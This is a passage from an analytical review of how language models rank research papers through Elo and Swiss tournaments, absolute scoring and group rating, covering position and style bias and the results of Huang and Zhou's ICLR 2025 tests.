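Zheng and colleagues combined random pairs with pairs of similar papers. To find similar papers, one model picks the 50 closest in meaning to each paper, and another picks the best 25 matches from those. The program then favours pairs in which each paper ranks high on the other's list. It also checks that the pairs connect the whole set, because two groups of papers can't be ranked against each other if no comparisons link them, even indirectly. The choice of pairs made little difference in their test, where rho was 0.409 with both kinds of pair, 0.409 with random pairs alone and 0.401 with similar pairs alone.

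Adaptive schedules use earlier results to choose the next pair. The Swiss system does this in rounds, and Xu and colleagues propose a version for adding a new chatbot to an existing leaderboard. As in a binary search, the newcomer first meets an opponent near the middle, then one higher or lower depending on the result. A new Bradley-Terry fit guides each choice. The newcomer needs about log₂ M opponents on a leaderboard of M chatbots, so 5 instead of 19 when M is 20. The rankings were nearly as good as those from playing every possible match.

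The method may not transfer well to papers. A match between chatbots averages the judge's verdicts over hundreds of instructions, which makes the result fairly dependable, but a match between two papers usually has only one verdict. If a judge is right 65% of the time, the chance that 14 verdicts in a row are all correct is about 1 in 400, and an early mistake sends the paper to the wrong part of the ranking.

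For the 11,513 papers that Huang and Zhou ranked, the schedules would need very different numbers of comparisons.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 66.3 million | 11,512 |
| 5% of all pairs | 3.3 million | 576 |
| Adding papers one at a time by the leaderboard method | about 145,000 | 25 |
| Random pairs, 25 per paper | 143,912 | 25 |
| Random pairs, 15 per paper | about 86,000 | 15 |
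| Swiss system, 14 rounds | 80,584 | 14 |

Comparing a fixed share of pairs becomes expensive as the set grows, because doubling the number of papers quadruples the number of comparisons. For the 634 papers Zheng and colleagues ranked, 5% of pairs is about 10,000 comparisons if each pair is counted once, though their cost estimate implies about 20,000.

The cost of a tournament depends on the price of each call as well as the number of calls. A Swiss tournament can't start a round until the previous one has finished, so Huang and Zhou paid the normal price for its calls, but they could send the Elo comparisons as a batch at half price. If both kinds of call used the same amount of text, the Swiss tournament cost about 12% more than Elo despite using 44% fewer comparisons.

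Adaptive pairing favours close contests, which are the most informative if the judge is reliable. But in the tests on chatbot answers, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent when the competitors were similar.

### Ratings that depend on the pool

A tournament ranks papers only against the others in its pool. Every Elo point that one paper gains comes from another, so if all papers start at 1500, the average stays at 1500 whether the pool is excellent or terrible. Rescaling the ratings doesn't make them absolute. Huang and Zhou converted theirs so that the lowest paper got a 1 and the highest a 10, but the best paper in a pool of weak papers would also get a 10.

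This is a problem for systems that use Elo to measure their own progress. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses. Its components are built on Gemini models. Some generate and criticise hypotheses, another compares them in an Elo tournament, and others use the results to refine the hypotheses and generate more.

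Gottweis and colleagues ran their system on 203 research goals and divided each run's hypotheses into ten groups by when they were created. Both the highest rating and the average of the ten highest rose from the earliest group to the latest, so the system's own judge, Gemini, rated later hypotheses higher. Because the system refines hypotheses using that judge's feedback, the later ones may be better science or may only be more likely to get high ratings from Gemini.

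A further test added outside competitors. Seven biomedical experts set 15 problems and supplied their own best guesses, which entered the tournament alongside hypotheses from Co-Scientist and five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist eventually earned the highest ratings, but the judge was still part of Co-Scientist.

Independent evidence comes from human experts and laboratory experiments. On 11 problems, experts who didn't know which system had produced each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact, and preferred them overall. Laboratory experiments also supported some of its proposals, including drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. These results support the hypotheses that the system and its users selected, but they don't show that a hypothesis rated 1600 is generally better than one rated 1500. Showing that would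 require testing some lower-rated hypotheses as well.

Adding a published paper to the pool can give the ratings an outside reference. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) describes a system that adds a published paper's abstract and measures progress by how far the average rating of its hypotheses rises relative to the abstract's. This allows a comparison with human work, but a single reference has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's single baseline.

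*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rates a new idea against many reference papers. Its database has 11,164 papers from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, with reviewer scores converted to a scale from 0 to 5 and adjusted for differences between conferences. A language model first rewrites the idea in a standard form that covers its aim, main advance, methods and planned experiments. The model then gives the idea a starting score and compares it with similar papers from the database on overall quality, contribution and soundness. An adapted Elo rule updates the idea's score after each comparison until the score settles.

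Suppose an idea rated 2.5 beats a paper that reviewers scored 3. If we use an invented K of 0.2 and replace the 400 in the Elo formula with 2, the idea's expected score was 0.36, so its rating rises by 0.2 × 0.64, to about 2.63. The rating keeps rising until the idea's wins and losses match what the rating predicts. Because the reference scores come from reviewers, the final rating should be readable on the reviewers' scale.

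Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 269 pairs of papers on similar subjects. GPT-4o picked the paper with the higher overall score in 55% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71%, Gemini 3 Pro in 81% and GPT-5 in 82%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are surprisingly high. If reviewers at all three conferences were as inconsistent as at ICLR 2025, even a judge who knew how an unlimited number of reviewers would rate each paper would match the order of the recorded scores in only about 81% of random pairs. All the decisions were public before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it may have memorized some of them.

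When GPT-5 was wrong, the two papers' scores differed by only 0.11 on average. Under the Elo rule, a result between equally rated papers still moves a score by half of K, contrary to Wang and colleagues' argument that mistakes between such close papers lead to small updates. These mistakes are less harmful because an idea should win about half its comparisons with papers of equal quality, so random errors there tend to cancel out.

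In a separate check on 100 pairs, the model agreed with PhD-level AI researchers on overall quality 71% of the time. In a sample of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025, LigBench gave accepted papers an average score of 2.55 and rejected papers 2.04. This supports the order in which it ranks papers but raises doubts about where it places them on the scale. The papers in the database average 2.83, and more than a third of them are rejections, so accepted papers should score above that average.

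The scores for model-generated ideas are even less plausible. Over 110 ideas from each model, GPT-4o averaged 0.67, GPT-5 averaged 3.69 and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.97. The judge is probably too generous to these ideas, since the scores would otherwise mean that GPT-5.2's untested ideas are far better than papers accepted at NeurIPS. This may be because a proposal can promise experiments that always work, or because the judge favors ideas written by a similar model. If the judge picks such an idea over almost every paper, the Elo rule will keep raising the idea's score, however good the reference papers are.

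## Position bias and other reasons a comparison flips

Tournaments use verdicts as evidence about which paper is better, but a verdict can also depend on how confidently a paper is written or which paper comes first in the prompt. Researchers can largely cancel the effect of order by varying it, but the effect of style is harder to remove.

### Style and chatbot answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether wording sways comparisons more than scores. They used chatbot answers rather than papers. The judges were four open models from 2024, two Llama and two Qwen2.5, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each judge gave single answers an absolute score from 1 to 7, and also compared answers in pairs, choosing one or calling a tie. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and the researchers combined the results, so position bias can't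 explain what they found.

The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. A judge first chose between two answers. Then o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change facts or correct errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, that counted as a flip.

| Style added to the losing answer | Flips, comparison | Flips, absolute scoring |
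|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges did no better than the small ones. However, MT-Bench questions often have no single right answer, and some rewrites may have been better. Without a neutral rewrite as a control, it's also unclear how many flips a change of wording alone would have caused.

Another test avoids the first problem because its right answers are known. Each of its 400 prompts set three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. One answer followed all three rules, and others broke one, two or three. The judges were told to consider only the formatting. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could usually pick out the compliant answer, whether by comparison or by scoring. When GPT-4 made the non-compliant answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially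 if the answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring accuracy hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the flip rates because the judges were clearly wrong to switch.

### Why comparing magnifies small differences

Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which both answers followed every rule. Absolute scoring gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. Pairwise comparison produced a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties.

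Suppose a judge's impressions of two equally good papers are 6.1 and 6.2, and the extra tenth comes entirely from confident phrasing. If the judge scores in whole numbers, both papers get a 6. If it has to choose between them, the more confidently phrased paper wins.

The same mechanism can help when the extra tenth reflects a slightly better experiment, because a comparison picks up a difference that a whole-number score loses. Some of the robustness of absolute scoring therefore comes only from score compression, since the scores never change if a judge gives everything a 6. Tripathi and colleagues say they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which should rarely produce exact ties. The many identical scores therefore suggest that they rounded the results or that the judges put nearly all the probability on one score. On a finer scale, absolute scoring would probably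 have a smaller robustness advantage over comparison.

Stable scores can also be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six chatbots and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. These chatbots rose sharply in the comparison-based ranking and moved less in the score-based one. But before this change, the scores had put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

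### Does this apply to papers?

The 35% figure isn't an estimate for research papers. Two papers usually differ in substance far more than two answers to the same question, so style is less likely to decide the comparison. Reviewers also count clarity as a merit, so a judge that responds to wording isn't always making a mistake. But papers near the acceptance threshold are often close in quality, as are papers paired late in a Swiss tournament, so style could matter more in those comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, partly because those models had strong position bias, so there is no matching figure for GPT-4o-mini, which judged the largest paper tournaments.

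Wording also affects the absolute scores that models give papers. Al-Amodi (2026), in *Surface or Substance?*, had GPT-4o-mini score ICLR 2024 abstracts from 1 to 100. Removing numbers, such as percentages and dataset sizes, lowered the score by 1.97 points on average, and adding plausible numbers to abstracts that had none raised it by 1.64. A two-point change out of 100 would usually disappear on a ten-point scale, but it might decide a comparison between two close papers. These edits change content as well as style, because an abstract that reports a 23% improvement tells the reader more than one that only claims an improvement.

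Baumann, Pei and colleagues raised model reviewers' scores for 60 papers with automatic rewrites that were mostly stylistic and added no experiments. Huang and Zhou point out that the rewrites made the language of the abstracts more confident. Absolute scoring therefore doesn't protect a conference from authors who polish their papers for a model. A direct test would have one model both score and compare the same rewritten papers, but nobody seems to have run one.

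Newer models also make mistakes of this kind when they compare research plans. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from papers chosen for talks or spotlights at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and wrote each one up as a proposal of about 1,050 words. They then made a copy of each proposal and planted one flaw in it, such as an unfair advantage for one method. The change typically affected about 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder of the two proposals.

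When models chose the flawed version, they often gave as a reason that it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to standard practice. One model identified that a proposal leaked information to the method it was testing, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. These features usually accompany careful work, which may be why they mislead a judge more easily than flattery would.

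### The case for comparing anyway

Overall agreement with human judgement matters more than resistance to style, and comparison sometimes matches human judgement better than absolute scoring does. Zheng and colleagues ran untrained models on their ICLR 2025 papers with two absolute scoring systems and a pairwise method that Zhang and colleagues designed. The scoring systems were The AI Scientist's reviewer and AgentReview, which simulates a panel of reviewers. The table gives each method's rho with the human scores.

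| Model family | The AI Scientist's reviewer | AgentReview | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.264 |
| Gemini | 0.166 | 0.107 | 0.235 |
| GLM | 0.303 | 0.264 | 0.302 |

Pairwise comparison beat AgentReview with all three model families. It did better than The AI Scientist's reviewer with Gemini, worse with GPT and equally well with GLM. With 634 papers, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, and the systems used different prompts and numbers of calls. The results still show that an untrained model can agree with reviewers at least as well by comparing papers as by scoring them, even if style sways its judgments.

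Examples in the prompt may also help comparison more than absolute scoring. Huang and Zhou cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT judged written explanations after being shown a similar, already scored example. With the example, ChatGPT agreed more with people when it compared two explanations, but less when it rated explanations on a seven-point scale.

### A model of position bias

Position bias fits easily into the Bradley-Terry model. Let g be the true gap in quality between two papers and b a bonus for coming first. The better paper's chance of winning is then:

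P(wins when first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b))

P(wins when second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − b))

Suppose the quality gap g is 0.4 and the bonus b for coming first is 0.8. Without the bonus, the better paper would win 59.9% of the time. With it, the better paper wins 77% of the time when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second, so a single comparison in the second order usually favours the worse paper. The average over both orders is 58.5%, close to the unbiased figure.

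Averaging removes the unfairness but doesn't recover all the lost information. Showing that the paper is better takes about a third more comparisons at 58.5% than at 59.9%. If the bonus were 2 instead of 0.8, the average would drop to 54.2%, and the judge would need more than five times as many comparisons as at 59.9%.

The bonus for appearing first matters most when the two papers are close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports this pattern in other judging tasks, and the model reproduces it with a constant bonus. If the papers are equally good, moving one from second position to first raises its chance of winning by 38 percentage points. If the quality gap is 2, the same move raises the better paper's chance by only 17 points.

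### When the order is fixed

The worst arrangement is to list papers in the same order throughout a tournament. Suppose every pair puts the paper with the lower submission number first. With a bonus of 0.8 for being listed first, the paper with the lowest number wins 69% of its comparisons against equally good papers, and the paper with the highest number wins 31%. More comparisons make this false ranking more precise. If the papers' true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, a typical gap between two papers is also about 0.4, and submission numbers will influence the final order more than quality does.

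Zheng and colleagues found position bias in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Before they trained it to compare papers, it strongly favoured the first paper in the prompt, and papers with lower identifiers ranked higher. After training, the ranking no longer correlated significantly with the identifiers.

The untrained model's ranking barely correlated with the human scores (rho = 0.084), but the fixed order may not be the main reason. Training both reduced the model's position bias and taught it about quality. Rerunning the untrained model with the order randomised would show how much of the poor result came from position.

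*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a more extreme example from general text. RRM-7B, a model built to judge answers, scored 75.8% on one benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing, but a test using only the favourable order would have made the model look like a fairly good judge.

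Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing at random from all ordered pairs, counting A–B and B–A separately. Each ICLR 2024 paper was in about 840 comparisons, so it should have come first in about 420, give or take 15. With a position bonus of 0.8, an imbalance of 15 changes a paper's share of wins by less than one percentage point. For EMNLP and CoRL, they ran every pair in both orders, so each paper came first exactly half the time. Position bias therefore can't explain the preferences they found for applied work and crowded topics, unless the bias depended on a paper's subject.

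### Judging each pair twice

Randomising the order of the papers requires no extra comparisons, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. Finding those verdicts requires having the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the two verdicts can differ by chance as well as because of the order. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, only the change of order can make its verdict switch.

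For the example with a gap of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.8, the two cases give these results:

| | Answers vary at random | Answers always repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Better paper wins both | 31% | 40% |
| Verdict changes with order | 55% | 37% |
| Worse paper wins both | 14% | 23% |
| Better paper's share of points, changes counted as ties | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Better paper's share of wins, changes discarded | 69% | 63% |

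*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of model judges on political-science tasks, sent each of 493 comparison requests twice and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the order of the two options changed the winner in almost 9%, so most of those changes came from the order rather than chance.

Counting changed verdicts as ties keeps every pair and gives the same share of points as averaging the two orders. Discarding changed verdicts separates the papers more clearly, but it loses 37% to 55% of the pairs in this example, and close pairs are the most likely to be lost. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, fits its Bradley-Terry model only to the verdicts that stay the same and lists the others separately. It argues that a changed verdict marks a pair the judge can't tell apart, which an average would hide.

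*Reconstruction* has two models judge each pair of hypotheses in both orders and counts a 2–2 vote as a draw. A draw can mean that both judges chose whichever hypothesis came first, or that each consistently preferred a different hypothesis. The program records which judges cast conflicting votes, so a researcher can tell these cases apart, but this record doesn't affect the points.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, comparing a paper with two different opponents is more useful for a ranking than comparing it with one opponent in both orders. In the example, using two opponents reduces the variance of a paper's share of wins by about a fifth. A sensible compromise is to randomise the order for every pair and judge only a sample in both orders, to measure how consistent the judge is.

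Researchers can also add the bonus b to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it together with the papers' values. This needs no extra comparisons if the order varies, but it assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair. *JEV versus LLMs* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The judge leaned towards the second item in one set of questions and had almost no average lean in another, yet swapping the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in the first set and 8.5% in the second. A judge can favour the first item in some pairs and the second in others, so the effects cancel on average but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Similarly, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that when models ranked lists of recommendations, evening out how often each position did well didn't necessarily make the models' preferences stable.

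### How consistent current models are

There seems to be no published figure for how often the newest models change their verdict on two full conference papers when the order is swapped. The closest evidence is from *Tampered ML*, where each model judged 1,858 pairs in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The 23-point gap is half the share of pairs it judged correctly in only one order, so its verdict changed in about 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, and its verdict changed in roughly 16% to 20%.

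| Judge | Task | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Research proposals, one with a planted flaw | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same proposals | 16% to 20% |
| Eight models in *LLMAdBench* (2026) | Chatbot answers containing advertising | 31% on average, 24% at best |
| Judge in *JEV versus LLMs* | Political-science tasks | 8.5% to 8.8% |

The rates for proposals are probably higher than they would be for ordinary papers. The two versions of a proposal were nearly identical, and Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models got right in both orders. Human experts also judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, and the others may not have had a better version. But full papers are much longer, which could create order effects that short proposals don't show.

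When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound proposal first. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the explanations and found that in 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw when it gave the correct verdict, so it wasn't just choosing whichever proposal came first. It could evidently detect the flaw, but missed or excused it when it read the flawed version first. In one example, a model called the same decision to exclude failed runs a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would reach the same verdict if the order were swapped.

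Order affected some models even when they chose correctly in both orders. When the sound proposal came second, several of them, particularly the Claude Opus models, reasoned longer and reported less confidence. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts a model's assessment of the sound one.

Differences in how accuracy is measured also make results hard to compare. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) counts a prediction as correct only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Si and colleagues reported 71.4% accuracy for single comparisons. A judge with that accuracy could score anywhere from 43% to 71% on the stricter measure, depending on how often swapping the order changed its verdict.

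### Position in a group, and in a rubric

Rating papers in groups also produces a position effect. In Huang and Zhou's tests, each prompt contained five papers, and papers listed earlier got higher scores. The correlation between position and score averaged -0.279 over seven runs, which means the first paper scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the fifth on average. The effect remained when Huang and Zhou assigned positions at random.

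That would be a serious disadvantage for a paper judged only once, from fifth place. The effect on the whole ranking is smaller. If positions are random, a correlation of -0.279 means that position accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Removing this effect completely would raise a correlation of 0.40 with human scores to only about 0.42. Rating each paper several times, in different positions and groups, would remove most of the position effect.

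Changing the groups would also reduce the influence of the other papers in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three chatbot answers, then replaced one of the three. The other two swapped places in 7% to 17% of cases.

Absolute scoring has no second paper to favour, but the order of the rubric in the prompt can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only that order, and the top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. The range was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias. The study didn't use research papers, but a conference that scores with a rubric would have the same reason to vary the rubric's order as a tournament has to vary the order of papers in each pair.

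## Five rating procedures tested on the same ICLR 2025 papers

The submission that got a 1 from all three ICLR reviewers and a 7 from GPT-4o-mini proposed to map a research field by turning its abstracts into points in three-dimensional space. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the methodology appeared sound, although it was given only the title and abstract. In another run, Huang and Zhou also showed it three similar papers from ICLR 2024, with average scores of 5, 3 and 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the submission might not be as innovative as the highest-scoring of these, but gave it a 7 again.

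A conference that used these scores to accept every paper rated 6 or higher would accept this one. The mistake could mean that GPT-4o-mini can't tell bad papers from good ones, or only that it scores nearly every paper above 6. To find out which, Huang and Zhou had the model judge the same papers in five ways.

### The five procedures

The main sample has 232 ICLR 2025 submissions, grouped into bands by mean reviewer score. Huang and Zhou took 30 papers from each band from 2 to 8, plus the few they could find in bands 1 (7 papers), 9 (13) and 10 (2). In the main test, GPT-4o-mini read only titles and abstracts.

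For absolute scoring, GPT-4o-mini rated each paper alone from 1 to 10. In a second version, the prompt also included the three most similar papers from a set of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, with their scores, as references. For group rating, the model scored five papers at a time. For the Elo and Swiss tournaments, it compared papers in pairs, and Huang and Zhou rescaled the results to the same 1-to-10 range.

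| Procedure | Rho with human scores | Average excess over human scores | Share of scores from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 0.422 | 2.13 | 97% |
| Elo | 0.410 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Group rating (mean of three runs) | 0.388 | 1.98 | 68% |
| Scoring with reference papers | 0.369 | 2.51 | 94% |
| Swiss system | 0.080 | 0.04 | 28% |

Absolute scoring and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. The difference in rho was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.127 to 0.151, so either method could be somewhat better. Their scores clearly differ in spread, partly because the tournament results are stretched to cover the whole scale. The stretching also pulls the tournament average towards the middle, close to the human average of 5.16, so Huang and Zhou warn against comparing score inflation between tournaments and the other procedures.

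The reference papers made inflation slightly worse. Huang and Zhou had chosen papers whose reviewers all gave the same score, because unanimous scores seemed reliable. Few very good or very bad papers qualified, and none of the chosen papers scored above 8. The average score of the three references therefore varied little across submissions, and GPT-4o-mini saw almost no examples of papers with very high or very low scores. Its own scores had a slight negative correlation with the reference scores (-0.119), so it wasn't simply copying them.

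### A threshold of 6

Reviewers gave 140 of the 232 papers a mean score below 6 and the other 92 a mean of 6 or more. Huang and Zhou first applied the same threshold to the model's scores. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| | Absolute scoring | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, of 140 papers below 6 | 6 (4.3%) | 93 (66.4%) |
| Accepted, of 92 papers at 6 or above | 92 (100%) | 56 (61%) |
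| Accuracy | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Kappa | 0.034 | 0.267 |

Absolute scoring and Elo had almost identical AUCs, at 0.682 and 0.672, so they contained about the same amount of information on which papers belonged above the line. Judged by these decisions, Elo was moderately good. Absolute scoring was useless because its threshold was 6, while GPT-4o-mini mostly distinguished papers by scoring them 7 or 8.

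A base-rate-matched threshold, which rejects the same share of papers as the human rule, uses those distinctions. It does not change the order of the papers, so any improvement in kappa comes from where the threshold is set.

In the sample of 232 papers, 87 shared GPT-4o-mini's highest score. Accepting only those 87 comes close to the human acceptance rate, and 53 of them had a mean reviewer score of 6 or more. Kappa rises from 0.034 to 0.336 with this threshold, while Elo's kappa at its own matched threshold is 0.225. The result for absolute scoring owes a little to luck, because the number of papers tied at the top score was close to the number needed to match the human acceptance rate. If 150 papers had tied, any threshold would have accepted either far too many papers or nearly none.

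The right threshold also depends on the model. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test, a cut-off at 6 would make sense for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it would let through many papers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated low compared with its other scores.

### All 11,513 submissions

Huang and Zhou then repeated absolute scoring, Elo and the Swiss system on every ICLR 2025 submission with scores. This time the absolute score was the mean of three runs. All 259,035 calls cost $30.37 in total. The decisions cover the 8,655 papers that authors had not withdrawn, and 59.5% of these papers had a mean reviewer score below 6.

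| Procedure | Threshold | Share of below-6 papers rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Absolute scoring | Matched | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo | Matched | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Swiss system | 6 | 80.6% | 58.1% | 0.061 |
| Swiss system | Matched | 62.8% | 55.6% | 0.078 |
| Rejecting everything | None | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

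Matching the rejection rate moves absolute scoring from last place to first. Its matched threshold was 7.67, which a paper reaches with, for example, two 8s and a 7. The Elo results barely change because the stretching had already put the threshold in nearly the right place. Absolute scoring's lead over Elo in kappa has a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.058, so it is probably real but may be tiny. Absolute scoring used three calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

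Huang and Zhou describe the matched threshold as a diagnostic, not something a conference could use, because it assumes that the true rejection rate is known. This seems less of a problem than they suggest, since a conference usually knows roughly how many papers it will accept, and turning any ranking into decisions requires the same number.

Neither method is good enough to be used for decisions. At the matched threshold, absolute scoring wrongly rejected about 56% of the papers with a mean of 6 or more. Rejecting the same number of papers at random would have wrongly rejected 62%.

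Every method was also less accurate than rejecting everything. A judge that rejects 59.5% of papers needs a kappa of about 0.16 to beat that baseline. Only about 48% of the papers that absolute scoring accepted at its matched threshold had scored 6 or more, so rejecting them too would have been slightly more accurate. A stricter threshold might have beaten the baseline if more than half of the papers above it had scored 6 or more, but Huang and Zhou published no absolute scoring results for stricter thresholds.

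They also checked the results against ICLR's recorded decisions instead of mean reviewer scores. After matching, absolute scoring again moved ahead, with a kappa of 0.118 against 0.095 for Elo and 0.085 for the Swiss system. Its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.2% for rejecting every paper, a difference of roughly 26 papers out of 8,655.

A method this weak overall can still be useful at the bottom of the ranking. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a system that scores manuscripts one at a time, on a sample in which about half the papers had been rejected. It defined the lowest-scoring group in five ways, including the bottom fifth and the 60 lowest papers. Under every definition, reviewers had rejected at least 87.2% of the group. This supports cutting papers by rank when the scores are poorly calibrated, but it doesn't show that the system could pick the best papers.

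### Why agreement fell on the full set

Elo's kappa at a threshold of 6 fell from 0.267 on the 232 papers to 0.076 on the full set, and its rho fell from 0.410 to 0.142. Mean reviewer scores were much closer together in the full set, with a standard deviation of 1.16 compared with 2.16 in the small sample, and 61.4% of the full set's papers scored at least 5 and less than 7. The acceptance rate hardly changed, so it can't have caused the drop.

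Small changes in reviewers' ratings can reverse decisions on papers in the middle of the scale. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 and simulated a conference that accepts the papers with the highest mean ratings. Changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one step would have flipped the decision for about 30% of submissions. A model tested on all submissions therefore has to predict many decisions that were nearly arbitrary.

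The narrower spread doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. By a rough calculation, it would lower Elo's rho from 0.41 to about 0.23 if GPT-4o-mini were equally sensitive to quality everywhere on the scale. The actual rho was 0.142, even though each paper had 25 comparisons instead of 10. GPT-4o-mini may be able to recognise terrible and outstanding papers but be poor at telling which of two middling papers is better. This would fit the small sample, where the Elo ranking matched the human order for 64.5% of all pairs but for more than 75% of pairs whose human scores differed by at least four points.

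Huang and Zhou recommend measuring kappa on a sample with the same spread of scores as the submissions a conference would receive. Their own figures support this, since a reader who saw only the 232 papers would expect three times as much agreement as Elo achieved in practice.

### The same number of calls

Elo used five calls per paper on the small sample, since 1,160 comparisons covered 232 papers. Absolute scoring used one. Huang and Zhou evened this out by scoring each paper five times and averaging the results. (Two papers lacked a complete set of scores, which left 230.)

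| Calls per paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.396 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.482 | 0.410 |
| Kappa at matched threshold | 0.288 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 0.225 |
| Kappa at 6 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.267 |

Averaging improved the order of the papers but did not improve decisions at a threshold of 6, because extra runs cancel out random variation between answers but not the inflation present in every run. Kappa at the matched threshold varies without a trend, partly because tied scores allow only an approximate match.

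Absolute scoring's lead of 0.482 to 0.410 is promising but not conclusive, because it is about half the margin of error for the difference in a single run (about 0.14 in either direction).

Huang and Zhou didn't compare the methods on the full set using the same number of model calls, which would have taken 12 or 13 scores per paper, but their repeated runs allow a guess at the result. Rankings from two single runs correlated at only 0.363, so averaging more runs should help considerably. The standard formula for averaging noisy measurements suggests that absolute scoring would rise from 0.204 with three runs to about 0.24 with twelve, compared with 0.142 for Elo. It also puts a single run at about 0.155, so scoring each abstract once may work as well as a 25-comparison tournament.

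Averaging absolute scores and Elo ratings helped little, even though their correlation of only 0.345 suggests that they make partly different mistakes. Rho rose from 0.204 to 0.211 and the matched kappa from 0.112 to 0.115, and both gains could be due to chance.

Elo still has one practical advantage in that it can produce a shortlist of any length. Absolute scores can't produce a top 20 here because 87 papers tie for first place. However, the Elo shortlist wasn't more accurate: 55% of its top 20 papers had a human score of 6 or more, while 20 papers drawn at random from the 87 would average 61%.

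### Abstracts and summaries

Huang and Zhou also tested whether GPT-4o-mini judged papers better when given more information about each one. A program extracted the text of each PDF, removed the captions, citations, references and appendices, and truncated the rest at 30,000 characters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words, either with no set structure or under the headings of background, method, results and limitations.

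The summaries made every procedure worse. Absolute scoring's rho fell from 0.422 with the abstract alone to 0.281 with a free summary and 0.310 with a structured one. Elo's fell from 0.410 to 0.243 and 0.320, respectively. Across all five procedures, the average was 0.334 for abstracts and below 0.2 for both kinds of summary. These averages slightly overstate the gap, because Huang and Zhou improved the way they formed groups for group rating but reran only the abstract version. Excluding group rating, the averages are 0.32 for abstracts, 0.19 for free summaries and 0.21 for structured ones.

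The summaries may have obscured useful differences between papers. The instructions asked for neutral, factual prose, and one model wrote every summary, so a weak paper and a strong one may have ended up sounding much the same. Huang and Zhou suggest instead that the summaries may have lost important information. This is less likely, because their prompt templates kept the abstract and added the summary after it, so the model had at least as much information as before. Absolute scores also rose further above the human average, by 2.70 points with free summaries and 2.55 with structured ones.

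The test doesn't show that abstracts are better than full papers, because GPT-4o-mini never judged a full paper. An abstract is also the easiest part of a submission to polish. Huang and Zhou call for checks on whether a model disadvantages particular research areas or groups of authors, and acknowledge that they didn't run any.

### Other models reverse the order

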